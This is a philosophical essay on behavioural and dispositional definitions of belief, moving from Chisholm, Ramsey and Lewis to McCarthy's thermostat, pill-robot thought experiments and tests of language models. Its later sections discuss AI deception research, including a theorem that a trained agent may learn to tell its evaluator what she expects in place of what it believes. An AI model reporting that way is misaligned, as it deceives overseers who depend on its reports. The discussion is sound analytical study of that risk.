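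Dispositionalists can use the method too. In *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, Schlosser suggests letting the variables stand for the causal bases of dispositions, the underlying properties that produce them, as a glass's molecular structure produces its fragility. Schlosser thinks this answers the charge of circularity, but rejects behaviourism for other reasons, including its trouble with inner speech. The definition now requires inner states that can interact with one another, whereas many dispositionalists wanted to define belief without making any claims about what is inside the believer. The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote similar "structural" definitions for machines.

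### Interpretationism

The American philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson asked what makes it correct to apply words like "believes", rather than trying to replace them.

Dennett's answer starts from a method of prediction that he called the intentional stance. Someone using it on the pill robot treats the robot as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given where it has been and what it could detect, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. They then predict that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if its beliefs were true. An engineer could instead predict the robot's route from its circuits, which Dennett called the physical stance, or from what its designers built it to do, which he called the design stance. The intentional stance needs far less information than the physical stance, and it still works when somebody has moved the pills. For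 Dennett, a system whose behaviour people can reliably predict this way is a believer, and there is no further fact about whether it really believes anything.

Davidson was more interested in language. He imagined an interpreter who has to work out at the same time what a speaker means and what he believes. If the speaker says "Es regnet" when it rains, the interpreter can conclude that this means "It is raining", but only by assuming that the speaker is usually right about the weather. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity.

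Chisholm asked for a condition that would cover each belief report separately. Interpretationists instead offer one condition for all the reports about a person, which is that they belong to the interpretation that makes the best rational sense of everything the person does. This definition doesn't have to list all the mistakes that might keep a belief from showing itself, because the interpreter attributes whichever mistake makes sense of the behaviour.

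In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson imagine an interpreter, an ideally rational being who knows every physical fact about a woman called Karla and has to deduce what she believes, wants and means. They use the interpreter only to illustrate the claim that the physical facts, together with some general principles of rationality, settle what Karla believes, whether or not anyone ever works it out. So although an interpreter has beliefs about other people, the account doesn't rely on those beliefs to explain Karla's.

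Curry (2023), in *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism*, thinks real interpreters matter more than this. A person has countless dispositions, and a dispositionalist has to explain why the disposition to go to the fridge and the disposition to be surprised if it is empty are parts of a single belief. In Schwitzgebel's theory, stereotypes group the dispositions, and Curry points out that a stereotype is a model people use to interpret one another. He compares beliefs to nutrients. A peach would contain the same chemicals if nothing could digest it, but there would be no reason to call them nutrients.

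Curry concludes that beliefs could not exist without interpreters, which seems too strong. If all the interpreters died, a surviving dog would presumably still expect its dinner. His argument about grouping requires only that the dog fit a model an interpreter could use.

### Accepting Chisholm's conclusion

Quine agreed with Chisholm that nobody could define intentional words without using other intentional words. In *Word and Object* (1960), he said that one could conclude from this either that the mind needs its own science or that talk of beliefs has no scientific basis, and he chose the second. He accepted everyday talk of beliefs, but thought a scientist describing what the world is ultimately like should mention only people's physical make-up and behaviour.

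Chisholm's failed definitions show only that two vocabularies do not match, so they do not settle which conclusion is right. Quine's main reason for distrusting belief reports came from his work on translation. He argued that two translators could write manuals that both fitted everything a community was disposed to say but translated some of its sentences in incompatible ways. Reporting somebody's belief means putting it into one's own words, so belief reports have the same problem. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the upshot is that no way of working out what people mean and believe is uniquely correct.

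The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars drew a milder conclusion. He and Chisholm argued about intentionality in letters they published in 1958. Chisholm held that thoughts come first and would be about things even if there were no language.

Sellars reversed the order of explanation by using the meaning of sentences to explain what thoughts are about. He imagined ancestors who could talk about public objects, behaviour and the meanings of words, but had no concept of thoughts. Then a genius among them suggested that people behave intelligently even when silent because something like speech goes on inside them. In this story, people understand what it is for a thought to be about tigers by comparing it with a sentence about tigers. Lewis borrowed the story and called it a good myth, by which he meant that our words for mental states have the meanings they would have if the story were true.

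Sellars agreed that statements about meaning are not disguised descriptions of behaviour. But he thought that "'Hund' means dog" tells an English speaker that "Hund" does much the same job in German as "dog" does in English, and that this does not require a special relation between minds and dogs. He was a behaviourist only in a loose sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as insisting on behavioural evidence for claims about the mind. Someone can require such evidence without defining belief as behaviour.

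Chisholm and Sellars disagree about whether anyone can describe a word's job without mentioning what its speakers think. Chisholm's case of Karl, who says "Hund" of a fox because he takes it for a dog, suggests that this is difficult. Sellars could answer that other speakers would correct Karl, and that their corrections are part of the word's job. But they would correct him only if they could tell that the animal was a fox.

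### A traveller at a crossroads

All these replies except Quine's work only if a person's behaviour, together with some general principles, favours one interpretation over its rivals. Ramsey's *Truth and Probability* (1926) provides a good test case. A traveller at a crossroads doesn't know the way, but sets off along the road he thinks is probably right. He then sees somebody far across the fields. The surer he is of his road, the shorter the distance he will be willing to walk to ask for directions.

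Suppose that arriving at the right place is worth r to him and arriving at the wrong place is worth w. Walking a distance x to ask costs him f(x), and p is his credence that he is on the right road. Ramsey assumes that people weight each possible result by how likely they think it is. The two options are then worth:

Carry on without asking: pr + (1 − p)w

Ask, and so arrive at the right place: r − f(x)

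Asking is better if f(x) is less than (1 − p)(r − w). If d is the distance at which he doesn't mind whether he asks or not, the two options are equally good, and so:

p = 1 − f(d)/(r − w)

If asking at that distance makes him worse off by 2, and arriving at the right place is worth 10 more to him than arriving at the wrong one, his credence is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8. If the difference is 20, the same behaviour gives a credence of 0.9. So, as in Geach's objection, someone who watches him turn aside at this distance cannot tell whether he is fairly sure and has a moderate amount at stake, or is surer and has more at stake.

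Ramsey's solution was to measure the traveller's values first, by offering him more choices. This method needs a proposition whose truth doesn't matter to him in itself, such as that a certain coin will land heads. Suppose he would rather arrive at the right place than the wrong one, but does not care whether heads sends him to the right place and tails to the wrong one, or the other way round. Ramsey defines a credence of one half in heads as having these preferences.

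The coin can then measure what is at stake. Offer the traveller a choice between letting the coin decide where he ends up and taking a walk that is certain to get him to the right place. The most he should be willing to pay for certainty is half of r − w. In the first case he will accept a walk that costs him up to 5, and in the second a walk that costs him up to 10. Choices involving the same coin can also compare the costs of different walks. Ramsey says that the difference in value between outcomes A and B equals the difference between C and D if the person is indifferent between these options:

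A if heads, D if tails

B if heads, C if tails

Once the outcomes have numerical values, Ramsey can define any partial belief. If somebody is indifferent between having A for certain and having B if q is true and C if it is false, then:

credence in q = (value of A − value of C)/(value of B − value of C)

Let A be arriving at the right place after asking, B arriving there without asking, and C arriving at the wrong place. The formula then gives the same answer as the one for the crossroads.

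Ramsey's method works only if the traveller understands the offers and believes they are genuine. Ramsey imagined an experimenter who had "the power of the Almighty" and could persuade the subject of it. Persuading the subject gives him a belief, so the method relies on some beliefs to measure others. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson report that Davidson rejected Ramsey's approach for a related reason. An interpreter has to describe the gambles in words, and so must already know the subject's language.

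Ramsey also knew that his psychology was too simple. It assumed that people do whatever they think is most likely to get them what they want. He called this theory "now universally discarded", but thought it close enough to the truth to be useful, like Newton's mechanics.

### What Savage's theorem adds

Ramsey only sketched his proof. In 1954 the American statistician L. J. Savage gave a complete one for a similar theory. Savage considered a person's preferences among acts, where an act is anything that produces a particular outcome in each possible state of the world. As Wilder puts it in an essay on whether language models have beliefs, the theorem shows that someone whose preferences are coherent enough must act as if maximising expected utility. It also shows that, if each outcome has the same value in every state, only one set of credences fits the person's preferences. The utilities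 are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit.

To be "coherent enough", the person must be able to rank every act, including fanciful ones, such as an act that would get the traveller to his village whichever road he took. If two acts have the same outcome in some state, that state must not affect which of them the person prefers. The size of the prize must not affect which event the person would rather bet on. Savage also assumed that the states can be divided as finely as one likes.

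People often violate Savage's conditions. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls, and another with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No probabilities fit this preference, because red and black would each need less than an even chance in the second urn, and their chances must add up to one. These people plainly have beliefs about the urns, so satisfying Savage's conditions cannot be necessary for having beliefs.

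A deeper difficulty is the assumption that outcomes have the same value in every state. The traveller whose credence is 0.8 is indifferent about asking. Asking wastes 2 if he is on the right road and gains him 8 if he is on the wrong one, because he gives up 2 to avoid losing 10. A second traveller might have a credence of only 0.5, but everything that happens matters four times as much to him if the road is right as if it is wrong.

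| | If the road is right | If the road is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First traveller | asking loses 2, weighted by 0.8 = 1.6 | asking gains 8, weighted by 0.2 = 1.6 |
| Second traveller | asking loses 3.2, weighted by 0.5 = 1.6 | asking gains 3.2, weighted by 0.5 = 1.6 |

The second traveller's values are 1.6 times the first's if the road is right and 0.4 times the first's if it is wrong. Once weighted by probability, the two men's values are the same for every option that depends on the road, so they will make the same choices. The second traveller's values need not be very strange, since a coin might well be worth more to him in a village with shops than on an empty moor.

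Savage's method would give both men a credence of 0.8, which is wrong for the second. A defender could treat having a coin in the village and having one on the moor as different outcomes. But Savage's theorem requires acts that combine any outcome with any state, including an act that gives the traveller a coin in the village when he has ended up on the moor. It is hard to see what he would be choosing if somebody offered him that act.

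Hattiangadi and Stefánsson find a similar problem in Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which they think Lewis and Davidson relied on. In Jeffrey's theory, preferences settle only the product of a proposition's probability and its utility. Suppose Karla thinks "it will snow in Copenhagen and I will have a successful career" is more likely than "it will snow in London and I will have a successful career". Unless there is no limit to how good things can get for her, another assignment of probabilities and utilities will fit all her preferences just as well but make the London proposition more likely.

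They argue that every existing theory of this kind has at least one of three faults: it leaves too many interpretations open, it sets conditions on preferences that ordinary people do not meet, or it needs information that nobody could get from the physical facts alone.

### Charity and natural contents

Elliott defends Lewis against criticism of this sort. He counts claims about Lewis's use of such theorems among the myths about his work, and shows that Lewis never required believers to be ideally rational. Lewis thought commonsense psychology assumes only that people are rational enough to make sense. He also expected many interpretations to fit a person's behaviour, even if an interpreter knew how the person would act after receiving any possible evidence. For example, if a new signpost favoured one of the roads, both travellers would adjust their credences and still agree about whether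 to ask.

Lewis therefore added constraints on what people are likely to believe and want. Wilder notes that any behaviour makes sense if one attributes sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences, and Lewis's constraint on basic desires is meant to exclude these. Lewis's example was a basic craving for a saucer of mud, which he considered unintelligible. It would also be unreasonable to suppose that the pill robot wants its client to go without her pills if it was built to deliver them and tells a nurse when they are missing.

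An interpreter can't rule out a desire just because it is strange, however. Johnson's wish to be rained on seems strange until one learns that he was doing penance. The interpreter has to consider how a desire fits into the rest of a person's life, which means attributing many other beliefs and desires at the same time.

Another constraint is that beliefs should be reasonable given the person's evidence, and this helps with the travellers. If a man has seen a map that shows his road leading to the village, it is more charitable to give him a credence of 0.8 than one of 0.5. If he has seen nothing that favours either road, 0.5 is the better choice. But the interpreter now needs to know what he saw and what he made of it, since a smudged map might have convinced him or left him guessing.

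Interpreters can also disagree about what is reasonable. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that three people with different evidence and values would each interpret Karla charitably and reach different results. McGinn, in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, denies that charity is necessary. He argues that if interpretation guaranteed that people's beliefs were mostly true, nobody could seriously worry that they might be wrong about the whole external world, yet people do. Davidson was willing to call the worry mistaken. McGinn's argument has less force against Lewis, whose constraint requires only that beliefs be reasonable, because reasonable people can be badly deceived.

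Lewis's remaining constraint favours natural contents over gerrymandered ones. Suppose someone suggests that the robot believes the pills are in the second drawer until the end of 2030 and in the third drawer after that. Everything the robot does before 2031 fits this suggestion as well as it fits the ordinary belief that the pills are in the second drawer. Lewis would reject the suggestion without further evidence about the robot, because its content is an artificial patchwork. This seems right, but it does not help with the two travellers, whose beliefs are about the same natural proposition and differ only in strength.

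Lewis accepted that when several interpretations did equally well, there might be no fact about which was correct. Davidson thought such cases were harmless, like the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. But switching temperature scales never changes which of two days was warmer, whereas switching between the rival interpretations of Karla changes which of two things she thinks more likely. Similarly, on one interpretation the traveller thinks he is probably on the right road, and on the other he has no idea.

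## Behavioural definitions written for machines

An engineer can know far more about the inner workings of a machine than an interpreter can know about those of a traveller at a crossroads. With a complete listing of the machine's program, she could in principle work out everything it will do without using the word "believes". John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, thought engineers should use the word anyway, and his *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) sets out when they may do so and when it is useful.

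On his view, attributing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps someone understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. Attributions are easiest to make for simple machines of known design, but most useful for machines that people only partly understand.

One of his examples is a time-sharing system, which divides a computer's time among many users. If the system fails to run one user's program, it may believe that he doesn't want a turn, has just had one or has used up his quota. An engineer can often test these possibilities while knowing very little about how the system works. Once she has found the false belief, she needs to read only enough of the program to see how the system stores it and what caused it. Diagnosing the fault from the full program listing would be much harder,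 because she usually can't observe the program's exact state, and simulating the program together with its surroundings might be a billion times too slow.

These are reasons to talk as if the system had beliefs. Whether doing so is legitimate depends on McCarthy's first test, which is harder to apply. If a nurse hears that a colleague believes the pills are in the second drawer, she learns that he will look there, that he will say so if asked and that an empty drawer would surprise him. She learns much less if she hears the same about a machine that only rolls to the drawer.

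### The thermostat's three beliefs

McCarthy's best-known example is a thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is a degree colder than the setting and off when it is a degree warmer. It does nothing between those points. He attributes to it the goal that the room should be all right and, at any time, one of three beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot or all right. It has no belief about whether the heating is on, who won the battle of Waterloo or what it believes. It also doesn't need to understand the concept of cold, because the structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" belongs to our language and not to the thermostat.

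McCarthy admitted that people can understand thermostats well without ascribing beliefs to them, and that he was partly trying to provoke. But he saw a small advantage in doing so, because the same three beliefs describe all thermostats, however they measure temperature. Ascribing beliefs also helps with repairs. If someone cuts the wires to the furnace, McCarthy would still say that the thermostat knows whether the room is too cold, much as a dispositionalist would say that the cut wires mask a disposition. When the upstairs of his own house overheated, he asked whether one of the thermostats had a false belief about the temperature. None did. A valve had stuck, so the control system had a correct belief about the temperature but couldn't change it.

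The American philosopher John Searle objected to attributing beliefs to thermostats in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He thought the study of the mind begins from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that denies this fact is false. He added that real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or reasonable, while a thermostat's states cannot.

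McCarthy replied that counting the thermostat as a believer is like counting zero and one as numbers. Nobody needs arithmetic to deal with a single object, but a theory of numbers is simpler if it includes zero and one. His standards also do not imply that everything has beliefs. He found it hard to attribute beliefs to cars, even though they are more complicated than thermostats, and stones have none because attributing beliefs to a stone explains nothing it does.

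This reply shows that the theory can distinguish a thermostat from a stone, but Searle wanted it to distinguish a thermostat from a person. A thermostat cannot doubt that the room is cold, draw a conclusion from it or be surprised to find the room warm, so it has almost none of the dispositions that dispositionalists such as Price and Schwitzgebel describe. It also seems to fail McCarthy's own test. If we hear that a guest believes the room is too cold, we expect her to put on a jumper, complain or ask about the window, but we can expect none of this from a thermostat.

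### Definitions that judge a whole set of beliefs

McCarthy preferred to start from a machine's internal states rather than use a purely behavioural definition of belief, because one mental quality can stop another from showing. For example, someone may think a colleague is thick-headed but be too polite to say so. For a machine of known design, an engineer can write a rule, B(s, p), that specifies which sentences p the machine believes in state s; the rule for the thermostat takes three lines.

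Such a rule applies only to the machine it describes. McCarthy thought it was impossible to write a single rule of this sort for every machine, so his general definition judges the rules instead:

A machine in state s believes p if and only if every reasonably good rule for attributing beliefs to that machine attributes p to it in state s.

Logicians call this definition second-order because it is about rules for attributing beliefs, not directly about machines. A good rule attributes beliefs that are mostly consistent, include some of their own obvious consequences and change sensibly as new information arrives. These beliefs, together with the machine's goals, should account for what it does. Anything the machine asserts should be among its beliefs unless there is reason to attribute to it a goal that involves lying. Of two rules that explain the same behaviour, the one that attributes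 fewer beliefs is better. The definition does not require the machine to contain any sentences, so it can also cover dogs and corporations.

McCarthy conjectured that many arguments against reducing mental concepts to physics are sketches of a narrower argument that these concepts need second-order definitions. Chisholm's argument is a good example, since his repairs to the definition of belief kept bringing in the believer's other beliefs and wishes. McCarthy, like Lewis, defines them all together.

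The drawback is that McCarthy's standards contain vague words such as "obvious", "plausible" and "reasonable", and he said that a good rule agrees with our ideas of what the machine would believe. He accepted this vagueness because he thought that two very different rules would hardly ever do equally well. He compared the task to solving a cryptogram, which almost never has a second solution unless the message is very short. The rival interpretations of Ramsey's traveller suggest that McCarthy was too optimistic about degrees of belief. Where two good rules assign different credences, his definition attributes neither to the machine.

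### Many uses of one word

In a 1991 survey, the computer scientist Robert Hadley distinguished six uses of "belief" in AI. He argued that some of the differences merely reflected the needs of different applications, while others were real disagreements about what belief is. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (Ma and Valton, 2023) cites the survey as a helpful catalogue.

The definitions that Ma and Valton collect differ widely. For the computer scientist Don Perlis, a belief is a piece of data that is true or false and that an agent can use in its reasoning, much like an axiom. In Judea Pearl's belief networks, each node stands for a proposition, such as that a patient has typhus, and the program recalculates the node's probability as evidence comes in. Ma and Valton take a mainly dispositional view, on which an agent with a belief tends to reason and act in ways that would be rational if the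 belief were true.

A thermostat has no beliefs in Perlis's sense, because it does no reasoning. A true sentence in a database might qualify even if no program ever acts on it, but a dispositionalist would not count it. So two papers that report on a system's "beliefs" may be measuring different things. Ma and Valton suspect that little would be lost by speaking of "belief-like states" instead. That is probably right for their subject, whether a program can wrong people by the predictions it makes about them, but it does not settle what makes a state belief-like.

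### Chisholm's repairs inside a known machine

Chisholm's definition of expectation failed because Jones's surprise depends on whether he takes somebody to be his aunt, not on whether she is there. For a machine, an engineer may be able to replace "takes" with the name of a state. Suppose the pill robot has a camera and a classifier, a program that sorts images into kinds. Whenever the robot examines something, the classifier writes a number in memory cell K, using 1 for the client's pills and other numbers for other things. The engineer can then replace "the robot takes it to be the pills" with "K contains 1".

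The other repairs have counterparts too:

| What the definition had to add for Jones | What it can add for the robot |
|---|---|
| He looks for his aunt | The search routine is running |
| He takes somebody to be her | K contains 1 |
| He believes he is at the railway station | The location cell contains the code for the second drawer |
| There is nothing he wants more | No task with a higher priority is waiting |

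If the robot has an alarm routine that starts when a search goes wrong, the whole definition might be:

The robot expects the pills to be in the second drawer if and only if it is in a state in which the alarm routine would start if the search routine finished, the location cell contained the code for the second drawer, no higher-priority task was waiting, and K did not contain 1.

This definition contains no intentional words but still allows for mistakes. If the classifier writes 1 for a bottle of sweets, the alarm stays silent although the pills are missing, as with Jones and the stranger. If a faulty wheel leaves the robot in front of the third drawer while the location cell holds the code for the second, the alarm may sound although the pills are where they should be. The repairs end because the program has a limited number of places where something can go wrong between the drawer and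 the alarm, and an engineer can list them.

Chisholm's argument relied on the failure of every definition attempted so far, so a successful one for even a single machine matters. He could respond as he did to the case of the dog, conceding that a simple expectancy can be defined physically but denying that the definition extends to Jones. But the robot's state is harder to dismiss than the cash register's knowledge that 7 and 5 are 12, because the robot, unlike the register, can misidentify what is in front of it.

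The definition has two limits. First, it applies only to this robot, and next year's model may have no cell K. Second, it identifies what the expectation consists in for this robot but does not give the meaning of "expects". A nurse who says that both robots expect the pills to be in the second drawer is not talking about memory cells, and she could be right without knowing that the robots have any. In McCarthy's terms, the definition is a rule for a single machine, and something else has to explain why the rule is a good one.

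It also assumes that code 1 stands for pills. The engineers may have trained the classifier on photographs that people had labelled, but those people labelled as pills whatever they took to be pills, so explaining the code by this training uses the word "takes" again. Both pills and certain sweets make the classifier write 1. If we ignore the training and consider only what produces the code, it would seem to stand for "pills or sweets of that kind", and the robot would never be mistaken about the sweets. Chisholm raised this problem about Karl, who said "Hund" of a fox.

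Success semantics offers a possible answer, since fetching the bottle gets the client her medicine only if the bottle contains pills. But this answer works only if the robot's goal is for her to get her pills, rather than to get something that makes K contain 1. If the program records success by checking K, only the designers' purpose or the robot's wider behaviour favours the first description of the goal. The regress has stopped in explaining how the robot works, but it continues in explaining what the robot's states are about.

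Whether the state is a belief in the ordinary sense depends on what else it does. If it only controls the alarm, few people would call it a belief except for convenience. If it also leads the robot to tell a nurse where the pills are and to work out when to order more, the word fits much better. Nobody can write such a definition for a language model just by reading its code. Training doesn't label the model's internal states, so researchers have to look for them with probes.

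### Acting as though one had observed it

A more recent definition needs no names for internal states. Francis Rhys Ward and three colleagues proposed it in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), as part of a definition of deception. In the form that Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, restate, it has two conditions:

An agent believes p if and only if it acts as though it had observed that p is true, and it would act differently if it had observed that p is false.

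To apply it, one compares what the agent does now with what the same agent would do after two different observations. Let p be the proposition that the pills are in the second drawer. Four machines might respond as follows:

| | With no new observation | After observing p | After observing that p is false | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful robot | goes to drawer 2 | goes to drawer 2 | calls a nurse | believes p |
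| Saboteur | locks drawer 2 | locks drawer 2 | leaves it unlocked | believes p |
| Unsure robot | scans every drawer | goes to drawer 2 | calls a nurse | believes neither p nor its denial |
| Trolley on a rail | stops at drawer 2 | stops at drawer 2 | stops at drawer 2 | belief cannot be identified |

The saboteur wants the client to go without her pills, but the definition still gives the right result. This improves on Ryle's account, which Geach showed depends on what the gardener wanted. The definition compares each agent with itself, so the agent's desires stay the same and nobody has to know what they are. It also rules out one of the rival interpretations that Stalnaker's definitions left open. On that interpretation, the robot goes to the second drawer because it thinks the pills are in the first and wants the client to go without them. Such a robot would go elsewhere after seeing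 pills in the second drawer.

The trolley stops at the drawer whatever it observes, so its behaviour is no evidence about p. But an agent may act the same way whether or not p is true and still have a belief about p. During a fire alarm, for example, the helpful robot would leave the room whatever was in the drawer, but it would presumably still have its belief about the pills. A fairer test would include other decisions, such as how the robot answers a nurse who asks where the pills are. The trolley makes no decisions, so this test would reveal no belief in it.

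Precautions are a bigger problem for the definition. A doctor who thinks her patient probably did not swallow a poison may still give him the harmless antidote. Suppose giving it carries a loss of 1, and leaving a poisoned patient untreated carries a loss of 1,000. If her credence that he swallowed the poison is 0.01, the expected loss from doing nothing is 10, so she gives the antidote. She would also give it if she had seen him swallow the poison, and would not if she had seen him pour it away. The definition therefore implies that she believes he swallowed it, although she thinks it 99% likely that he did not.

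Ward and colleagues' definition draws on the notion of acceptance, which is roughly acting as though a proposition were true. A barrister can accept that her client is innocent for the length of a trial while privately thinking him guilty. In this sense, the doctor does accept that her patient has swallowed the poison. But relying on acceptance means granting Chisholm's objection to Braithwaite, that acting on a proposition is not the same as believing it. Acceptance may be enough for a study of deception, because a deceiver often cares mainly about what the victim will do. It also covers victims whom nobody has lied to. In a game that Starace and colleagues describe, a deceptive character misled players almost entirely through true statements and selective framing.

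Chisholm would also have questioned the word "observed". In a formal model, an agent observes p when the value of p is an input to its decision. For a real robot, somebody has to decide which camera images count as observing that the drawer is empty, and an image that the classifier misreads should not count. The definition therefore relies on the same sort of named state as the previous one. Mathematical beliefs are a harder problem, since it is unclear what would count as observing that 17 times 3 is not 51.

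### A world model from a series of choices

Testing one proposition at a time would be a slow way to find out what a machine believes. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that the choices of a sufficiently capable agent reveal its world model, meaning its estimates of how likely each action is to lead from any one state of the environment to any other.

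The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can always see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The goal and the history so far determine the agent's action. Each goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent must also be competent enough that, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its maximum failure rate.

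Suppose that P is the true probability that a certain action leads from one state to another. Then anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can calculate an estimate of P that satisfies:

|estimate − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

In the proof, an experimenter offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a bottle 80% of the time, and the robot must make ten attempts. The experimenter gives it the goal of succeeding either at most r times or more than r times, and its first action commits it to one or the other. When r is 7, "more than 7" has a probability of about 0.68, so an ideal agent chooses that. When r is 8, "at most 8" has a probability of about 0.62, so it switches. The experimenter sees the switch at 8 out of 10 and estimates that the gripper succeeds 80% of the time. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which is why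 the bound includes δ.

If the agent can handle goals of depth 101 with a failure rate of at most 10%, the bound for the gripper is about 0.06, and it falls to about 0.006 for goals of depth 10,001. The bound is less informative for rare events. If the gripper crushes a bottle once in a thousand attempts, the bound at depth 101 is nearly 0.005, about five times the probability, so a competent agent need not have learned how often this happens.

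The result also depends on goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next state while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. The method can still work outside the theorem's assumptions. Richens and colleagues tested it in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents that failed completely at some goals. The theorem guarantees nothing useful about such agents, but the method's average error fell as they learned to achieve longer goals.

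For a theory of belief, the most important assumption is that the experimenter sets the goals. Ramsey had to measure the traveller's values before he could measure the traveller's credence, whereas here the desires are known from the start. But the method recovers the truth about the environment, because a competent agent's choices are guaranteed to reflect it. A theory of belief also has to allow for the agent's mistakes, which the method does not recover. Richens and colleagues describe a variation that does. If the agent is nearly as successful as possible by the standards of its own model, the same procedure returns that model, whether or not it is accurate. Because this variation assumes that the agent has a model, it can reveal what an agent believes but not whether it believes anything.

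The paper makes no claim about what the agent knows, or about whether it uses the model to plan. It proves only that the agent's choices contain the information. The theorem also assumes that the agent can always see what state it is in, so it leaves out the kind of belief this discussion began with, where a robot goes to the second drawer by mistake because it can't see into every drawer.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions. The extended theorem covers agents that choose partly at random, as long as δ is less than one half. An agent with a higher failure rate could choose between the two bets by coin toss every time and reveal nothing. The theorem also covers agents that cannot see everything, even in an environment where all the states look the same. Cifuentes finds this result somewhat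 counterintuitive and explains that the goals concern the real states, so an agent can achieve one without realising it. After its first choice, the best the agent can do in these bets is move at random. The first choice shows, for example, how likely the agent is to succeed with the gripper, but not where it thinks the pills are now.

### When answers do not reveal beliefs

Asking a robot where it thinks the pills are reveals its belief only if the robot is honest. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, whose authors include Ward and Richens, is about whether developers can train a system to be honest by rewarding it for good answers. It represents the agent's beliefs as a model of what causes what, which may differ from the true one. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value that the agent's own model makes most probable. A referee who ignores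 his linesmen's accurate report because he wrongly thinks they have taken bribes gives an honest decision that is not truthful.

The paper first proves that if an agent is capable enough, and its observations are enough to settle the question, then its honest answers are exactly its truthful ones. Developers could therefore hope to produce honesty by rewarding true answers, but they can reward only the answers they judge to be true.

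Suppose a nurse trains the pill robot to report whether a bottle contains the right pills. She checks its answers by reading the label, but the robot can identify the pills themselves with a scanner. If some labels are wrong during training, and the robot can predict which, it earns the most reward by agreeing with the label. The paper proves that, under these conditions, every robustly capable agent will give answers it does not believe. An agent is robustly capable if it does as well as possible by the training reward however circumstances change.

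Now suppose every label is right during training. A robot that reports what is in the bottle and a robot that reports what the nurse will think is in it give the same answers and get perfect marks. Their answers differ only later, when a pharmacist mislabels a bottle. The main theorem generalises this case. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances, then a training method that does not favour any one of several equally capable agents may produce the one that predicts the evaluator.

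The theorem does not give a probability, so honest agents could still be the usual outcome. It also doesn't apply to a method that favours honest agents for some other reason, or that gives feedback on a system's inner states as well as its answers. And it assumes that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, which may make the problem look easier than it is.

The two theorems are compatible because one fixes the agent's goal and the other leaves it open. Richens and colleagues can infer a world model from the agent's choices because they know its goal. The nurse doesn't know whether her robot is trying to tell the truth or to match her opinion, so she can't tell from its answers what it believes. Geach's objection about the watering can therefore applies to assertions too.

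Ward and colleagues' definition gives a similar result for the robot that predicts the nurse. When the label is right but the pills are wrong, the robot reports that the bottle is fine, as it would if its scanner had found the right pills. Its report does not depend on what is in the bottle, so the report cannot be used to identify its belief about the contents. But suppose the robot also has to choose which bottle to take to the client, who reacts badly to the wrong pills. If it leaves the bottle on the shelf, and would have taken it had the scanner found the right pills, then by this definition it believes that the pills are wrong, even though it told the nurse that the bottle was fine.

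## Language models tested against dispositional criteria

A robot that misleads a nurse can still reveal what it believes through its actions, such as leaving a bottle on the shelf. A chatbot has fewer ways to reveal its beliefs because nearly all it does is produce text. Anyone applying a dispositional definition to a chatbot therefore has to specify which patterns of text count toward having a belief, and then check whether the model produces them.

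### Schwitzgebel's five conditions

Schwitzgebel proposes conditions for belief*, his term for belief without any requirement of consciousness. A language model might have the belief* that p if:

1. Asked directly about p, it consistently answers that p, in these or similar words.
2. It often states p, or things that fit with p, when p bears on something else it is writing.
3. It rarely denies p, professes ignorance about p, or denies something that plainly follows from p and its other beliefs*.
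4. When p and its other beliefs* plainly imply q, and q matters to what it is about to write, it commonly states q or enters a state that makes it easier to state q later.
5. These dispositions are fairly stable, unless somebody presents new evidence against p.

A program that did nothing except print "Cobalt is two elements to the right of manganese" when asked would meet the first condition but fail the second and fourth, because it could not use the sentence for anything else. Words such as "often" and "rarely" are vague, but Schwitzgebel thinks they should be, since words for personality traits are just as vague.

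In March 2025 he asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two to the right of manganese. It answered iron. It then explained that manganese has atomic number 25, so the element must be number 27, which it again identified as iron. Next it listed iron as number 26 and cobalt as number 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. At other times it answered correctly. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes rated waffles above eggs, sometimes rated eggs above waffles, and sometimes chose only when pressed.

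Schwitzgebel concluded that the models of that time did not generally meet his conditions, and that they probably had no beliefs* about manganese's neighbours or the merits of waffles. He thought they did well enough on widely known facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. He saw no sharp line between the two kinds of case, and recommended attributing a belief* whenever the attribution is good enough for the purpose. Newer models have replaced both of the ones he tried, so his examples now mainly illustrate how to apply the conditions. They also show that a model can meet the conditions for some propositions and not others. A person with no settled view about waffles would also give varying answers, and we would not conclude from this that she had no beliefs at all.

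The list does not allow for lying. A model that denied p whenever a customer wanted to hear that p was false would fail the third condition, however well it used p in the rest of its work. On Schwitzgebel's account of human belief, the wish to please can count as an excuse, as Joe's stinginess about his beer does. A fuller list for machines would need to allow for such excuses, and testers would then have to find out what the model was trying to do.

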